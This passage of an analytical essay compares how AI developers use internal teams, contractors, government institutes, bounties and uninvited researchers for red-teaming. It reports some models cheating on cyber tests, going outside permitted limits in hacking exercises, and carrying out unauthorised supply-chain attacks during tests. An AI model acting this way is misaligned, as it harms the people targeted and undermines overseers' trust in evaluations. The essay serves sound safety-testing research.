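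Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four described cases where it happened just before release. A basic design fault is very expensive to fix at that point, so managers have a reason to hope nobody finds one. One participant said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another had helped break into the systems behind a weather-prediction service and found that his team could pause the service's sensors. The defenders could not fix the weakness. He said that leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

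These two stories are the study's strongest evidence that pressure at work can suppress findings, and both come from the participants who worked for red-teaming firms. They suggest that a hired team can face the same pressure as an in-house team, because its own managers want to keep the client happy. They don't show that in-house teams are more compromised than contractors.

The in-house participants described milder conflict. At a company with a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup, staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer expected regulators to pursue only the worst offender, so it aimed to be "the second least compliant" and put shareholders first.

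Regulation can also narrow what teams look for. The outside expert had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. At a social media platform, four staff members each watched for their own set of keywords. This work is easy to organise and report to a regulator, but it misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed word, such as a chatbot politely giving a child misleading information.

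Ren and colleagues also argue that familiarity makes in-house teams less creative, because red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. This is plausible, but the participant they quote in support is a university researcher, and nobody compared insiders' attacks with outsiders'. Outsiders can get bad instructions too. The expert on the government project said that a manager told the red team not to bother with attacks already described online, because engineers would have fixed them. AISI's success with a publicly known weakness shows that this assumption is dangerous.

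Red teams in the study were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said that managers gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about how it affected them. People in such positions may find it hard to insist that a company delay a release.

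The accounts of these 17 participants don't show how common any of this is. All of them worked in China, more than half had less than a year's experience in red-teaming, and Ren and colleagues recruited some through other participants. The researchers didn't ask the managers for their views. But the incentive behind the pressure exists outside China too, because finding a problem late is expensive anywhere, and some of Ofcom's experts also said that firms skip repairs in the rush to launch.

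Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, so that teams find faults while they are still cheap to fix. This favours keeping an in-house team, because few outsiders will have access to an unfinished product. Ren and colleagues also want teams to study users. When they asked participants whom the tests were meant to protect, participants gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers".

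### Why developers bring in outsiders

OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company uses outsiders because they can discover new risks, find ways around safeguards, supply specialist knowledge and give an independent view.

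Red teamers found cases where GPT-4o, a model that can speak, unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Red teamers testing DALL-E found a type of request that got past its protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the protections before release. Scientists assessed the o1 models' knowledge of laboratory safety and ability to design biological experiments.

These findings are useful, but the paper doesn't say whether OpenAI's staff had looked for the same faults and missed them. A company might learn as much by giving its own staff more time. Outsiders are most clearly useful for specialist knowledge, since few developers employ experts in every branch of law, medicine and regional politics. Ahmad and colleagues expect this need to grow because, as models get better at difficult subjects, fewer people will know enough to recognise a dangerous answer.

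OpenAI's staff and the outside red teamers share the work. Staff usually choose the first priorities because they have seen earlier test results and know what the model can probably do. The company then recruits the red teamers, decides which version they will attack and gives them instructions. In open-ended exploration, the instructions may let them try whatever they like. The red teamers record their prompts, the model's answers and how serious they think each problem is. Staff then check each example against OpenAI's policies. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

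OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red teamers' own. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote requests that broke its policy. Staff can use these tests to check every later version for faults that outsiders found.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that outside testers may gain an unfair advantage in business or research from seeing a model early. Outsiders may also learn of a little-known jailbreak, and misuse could spread faster if it leaked. Sometimes legal problems or intellectual property concerns make outside testing impractical, so staff have to do the work.

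### Government institutes

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company was one of the first to sign such an agreement.

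Governments know things that companies don't. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they have particular expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker would operate. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA's help is the extreme case of a company drawing on government knowledge.

Both developers gave the institutes much more access than the public gets. Anthropic, for example, had each institute evaluate several versions of a safeguard. Repeated access lets testers check whether a fix worked, but it doesn't always extend to the final version. AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

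The government researchers found "previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques", according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent body, says both companies made concrete security improvements as a result. OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), brainai-pro.pages.dev's unofficial summary of the company's announcement.

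This is the best evidence that outsiders find faults that staff have missed, but it doesn't show that outsiders are better at finding them. The companies had presumably already fixed the problems their own staff had found, so anything the institutes found would be new, and a second internal team might have found some of it too. The companies and institutes also wrote these accounts themselves, and both had reason to present the partnership as a success.

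AISI has been willing to publish unflattering results. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In July, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A contractor hoping for more work from OpenAI might have been more reluctant to name the company's newest model in a headline. AISI's publications don't show what it left out or whether developers asked for changes.

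Government institutes can also make mistakes. In the 2026 tests where agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet, AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, according to OpenAI.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic object instead that the British and American institutes use different tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare models that different institutes have tested. It is weaker as a criticism of red-teaming, where testers are supposed to change their approach as they learn. If every institute used the same attacks, they would tend to miss the same faults, and developers could prepare for the tests.

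### Bounties and public events

Public red-teaming events bring in people whom a developer would probably never hire. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They conclude that the events are valuable as public education because participants learn what generative AI can do and how it fails.

That benefit doesn't depend on finding anything new. If 500 people spend an afternoon discovering that a chatbot invents legal advice, they will be more careful with the next answer they get, even if the developer learns nothing. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly an event has tested a model.

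Singh and colleagues mainly criticise red-teaming for involving the public too late. Participants evaluate systems that companies have already built and have little say in those still under development. They can show, for example, that a benefits chatbot gives disabled people bad advice, but they can't question whether a government office should have replaced its staff with a chatbot. Singh and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, and to start from people's everyday experiences of harm. Like Majumdar and colleagues, they don't show that a wider exercise finds more faults, but their argument is also about fairness, which doesn't depend on the number of faults.

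They also ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". That question applies in practice to competitions such as Gray Swan's in 2026, where the prizes came to about $86 per participant. Some participants surely enjoyed themselves and learned useful skills, but the companies still got their attacks for far less than paying everyone by the hour would have cost.

Singapore's challenge suggests that the public can find different faults from staff, because participants added new kinds of bias to the list before testing began. The interviews and observations don't measure whether the two groups find different faults.

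Bounties pay individuals for the faults they report. Longpre and Appel criticise AI companies for often limiting bounties to security flaws, and want them to cover safety as well. A company might pay someone who finds a way to steal another user's data, but have no form for reporting that its chatbot gives dangerous advice to depressed people.

This is difficult because a company has to decide which reports deserve money. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that people can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. With harmful content, nobody may know how often a prompt will work or why, and people disagree about what counts as harm. As a partial solution, Longpre and Appel suggest that reports include figures on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 30 of 100 similar conversations is much easier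 to assess than a screenshot of one.

### How one developer combined them

Reflection, an American developer, used several of these arrangements for Beam, its first open-weight model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests.

| Testers | Arrangement | What they did | What Reflection reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Hired | Automated attacks, with up to 200 attempts per scenario | Under half of the biological and chemical scenarios broken, but most of the others |
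| Irregular | Hired | Private tests of hacking ability | Average success of 43% to 60% on separate tasks, but no complete operation |
| Handshake and Mercor | Hired | 1,500 hours of red-teaming in 13 categories of harm | No success rate |
| Reflection's staff | In-house | Over 2,000 attempts in 96 hours | No success rate |
| The public | Bounty | Three-week competition on indirect prompt injection | Still running |

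Reflection's contractors put in 1,500 hours of red-teaming and its staff 96, a ratio of about 16 to 1, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 1,500 hours sound like paid working time, while the 96 could be elapsed time with several people working at once. Reflection doesn't say how many faults either group found, so readers can't tell which was the better use of money. It says it trained the model on failures from earlier rounds of the contractors' work, so that work influenced the final version.

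Reflection groups all these tests, including those by its own staff, under the heading "Predeployment Third Party Assurance Evaluations". In Longpre and Appel's terms, nearly all are first-party or second-party. The public competition comes closest to third-party testing, but Reflection is one of its sponsors. A customer who read only the heading would overestimate how many independent people had examined the model.

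The hired testers did produce some unwelcome results, and Reflection published them. Gray Swan gave Beam a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted limits, and it did so in four of five attempts. When it could solve the exercise within the limits, it stayed within them in all five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate in the first case could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. But the pattern fits what happened in the summer of 2026, when models from several developers attacked real organisations during tests.

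(The account of Gray Swan's work is confusing in places. It gives 50 scenarios for biological weapons and 50 for chemical weapons, but each breakdown by subject adds up to 150. Perhaps Gray Swan chose 50 from a larger set.)

Because Reflection published Beam's weights, uninvited researchers now have better access to it than most contractors get to a closed model.

### Can a paid outsider be independent?

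Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Reducing a real conflict makes the test better, but if hiring outsiders reduces only the appearance of one, people trust the test more even though it hasn't improved.

A developer that hires its red team can affect the result in many ways, even without dishonesty. It chooses the people, the subject, the version of the model and the time available. In OpenAI's process, it also judges which findings break its policies. It may decide what the public hears, and it decides whether to hire the same people again. The two contractors in the Chinese study faced pressure from their own leaders to go easy on the defenders, as one would expect if a firm's income depends on satisfied clients.

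Developers reply that they can't open an unreleased model to everyone because it contains trade secrets, and a leaked jailbreak could help criminals before anyone has fixed it. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming of the most advanced systems needs strict control of access and information, as well as responsible disclosure. A vetted contractor with access to a model's safeguards may also find faults that a completely independent researcher, limited to the public product, could not.

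This is a good reason to vet testers and to keep a working attack secret until the developer has fixed it, but it doesn't justify giving the developer a permanent veto over whether testers can say they found something serious. A contract could keep the prompts secret and still let testers say how severe the faults were.

Who decides what gets published may matter more than who pays for the testing. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and any competent team has a 40% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one team and must publish the result has a 40% chance of an undeserved clean report. If the developer instead hires five teams that work independently of each other, and chooses which report to publish, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one clean report. The public could then be misled even if every team was honest. If the developer had to publish all five reports,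 the chance that none of them mentioned the fault would be only about 1% (0.4⁵).

Companies in other fields also normally pay the people who examine them. They pay the accountants who audit them, for example, but those accountants work to standards that the company didn't write and can get into legal trouble for approving false accounts. AI red-teaming has no comparable system yet. Ahmad and colleagues say that it needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI deserves credit for the fact that its own staff wrote this, since such thresholds would limit the company's freedom to judge its own results.

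### Uninvited researchers

Researchers who work without the developer's permission have the most independence and the least legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either could cover ordinary red-teaming. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers therefore don't report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer even when a flaw affects several. Their post gives no figures, which would be hard to collect because people who stay silent for fear of legal action are unlikely to say so.

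Their post introduces a paper whose 34 authors propose changes for everyone involved. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Developers would set up a channel where researchers could submit these reports anonymously and discuss the repair. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes it hard to do either, or to sort urgent reports from trivial ones.

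The most important proposal is a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. The protection depends on those rules, because a company could forbid so much that almost no useful research would qualify. Longpre and Appel therefore want the rules to cover a wide range of flaws. A developer also can't waive criminal law, so its promise wouldn't protect someone whose test had produced child sexual abuse material.

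They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected, which could include the model's developer, the sites that host it, the companies that have built apps on it, and government agencies. The public would find out after a delay. This would help with attacks that work on several models. The Frontier Model Forum already passes information between its members, but uninvited researchers and most of the companies that build products on these models aren't members.

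A central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, so it would need very good security. It would also need funding for staff to check the reports. These are reasons to design the centre carefully, but the present arrangement has risks too, since a researcher who doesn't know whom to tell may tell nobody or post the attack online.

The proposal's supporters come from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The last two sell platforms for reporting flaws, so they stand to gain if developers follow the advice. That doesn't make the advice bad, and ordinary software security has used such platforms for years.

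### What the law adds

Developers could do all of this without new laws. Ren and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of leading experts agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should take a series of precautions, including outside audits and external red teams. However, agreeing in a survey does not commit anyone to act, and it leaves each developer to decide who counts as an outsider.

According to Singh and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to disclose what they have done to test them adversarially. This requirement makes it harder to skip such testing entirely. But a developer could disclose an exercise run entirely by its own staff, so disclosure alone doesn't guarantee that anyone independent has seen the model.

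Some teams in the Chinese interviews responded to a legal duty by testing for what regulators had listed and little else. University researchers in the study said they reported findings directly to regulators, while companies mostly tried to avoid attention. A rule that required outside testers but let the developer define their task could produce equally narrow testing, with a contractor working through the list instead of an employee.

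### A comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given an internal and an external team the same target under equal conditions. In the existing evidence, the teams' circumstances always differ in several ways at once. In 2022, Anthropic's staff found attacks that its crowdworkers had missed, but the two groups worked under very different conditions. The government institutes found faults that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed, but the institutes started testing after the companies had done their own tests. Reflection used both kinds of team on Beam but did not report what each found.

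A fair comparison would give several internal and several external teams the same model version, access and number of hours. With only one team of each kind, a single gifted red teamer could decide the result. Graders would judge the findings without knowing who had made them. Developers could run this fairly cheaply, since many already pay for both kinds of testing. However, it would measure only skill, and a separate study of real releases would be needed to find out whether teams dare to report serious faults and whether developers then fix them.

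If the two teams work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many faults both have missed. Suppose the internal team finds 40 faults and the external team finds 30, with 12 in common. The internal team has then found 12 of the external team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 100 in total. The two teams have found 58 between them, which leaves around 42 undiscovered.

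Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is never true. Both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate of how many faults remain will be too low. The method also works only if the teams don't share their findings beforehand. OpenAI's staff often give outside red teamers guidance based on what the staff have already seen, which saves time but would spoil the estimate.
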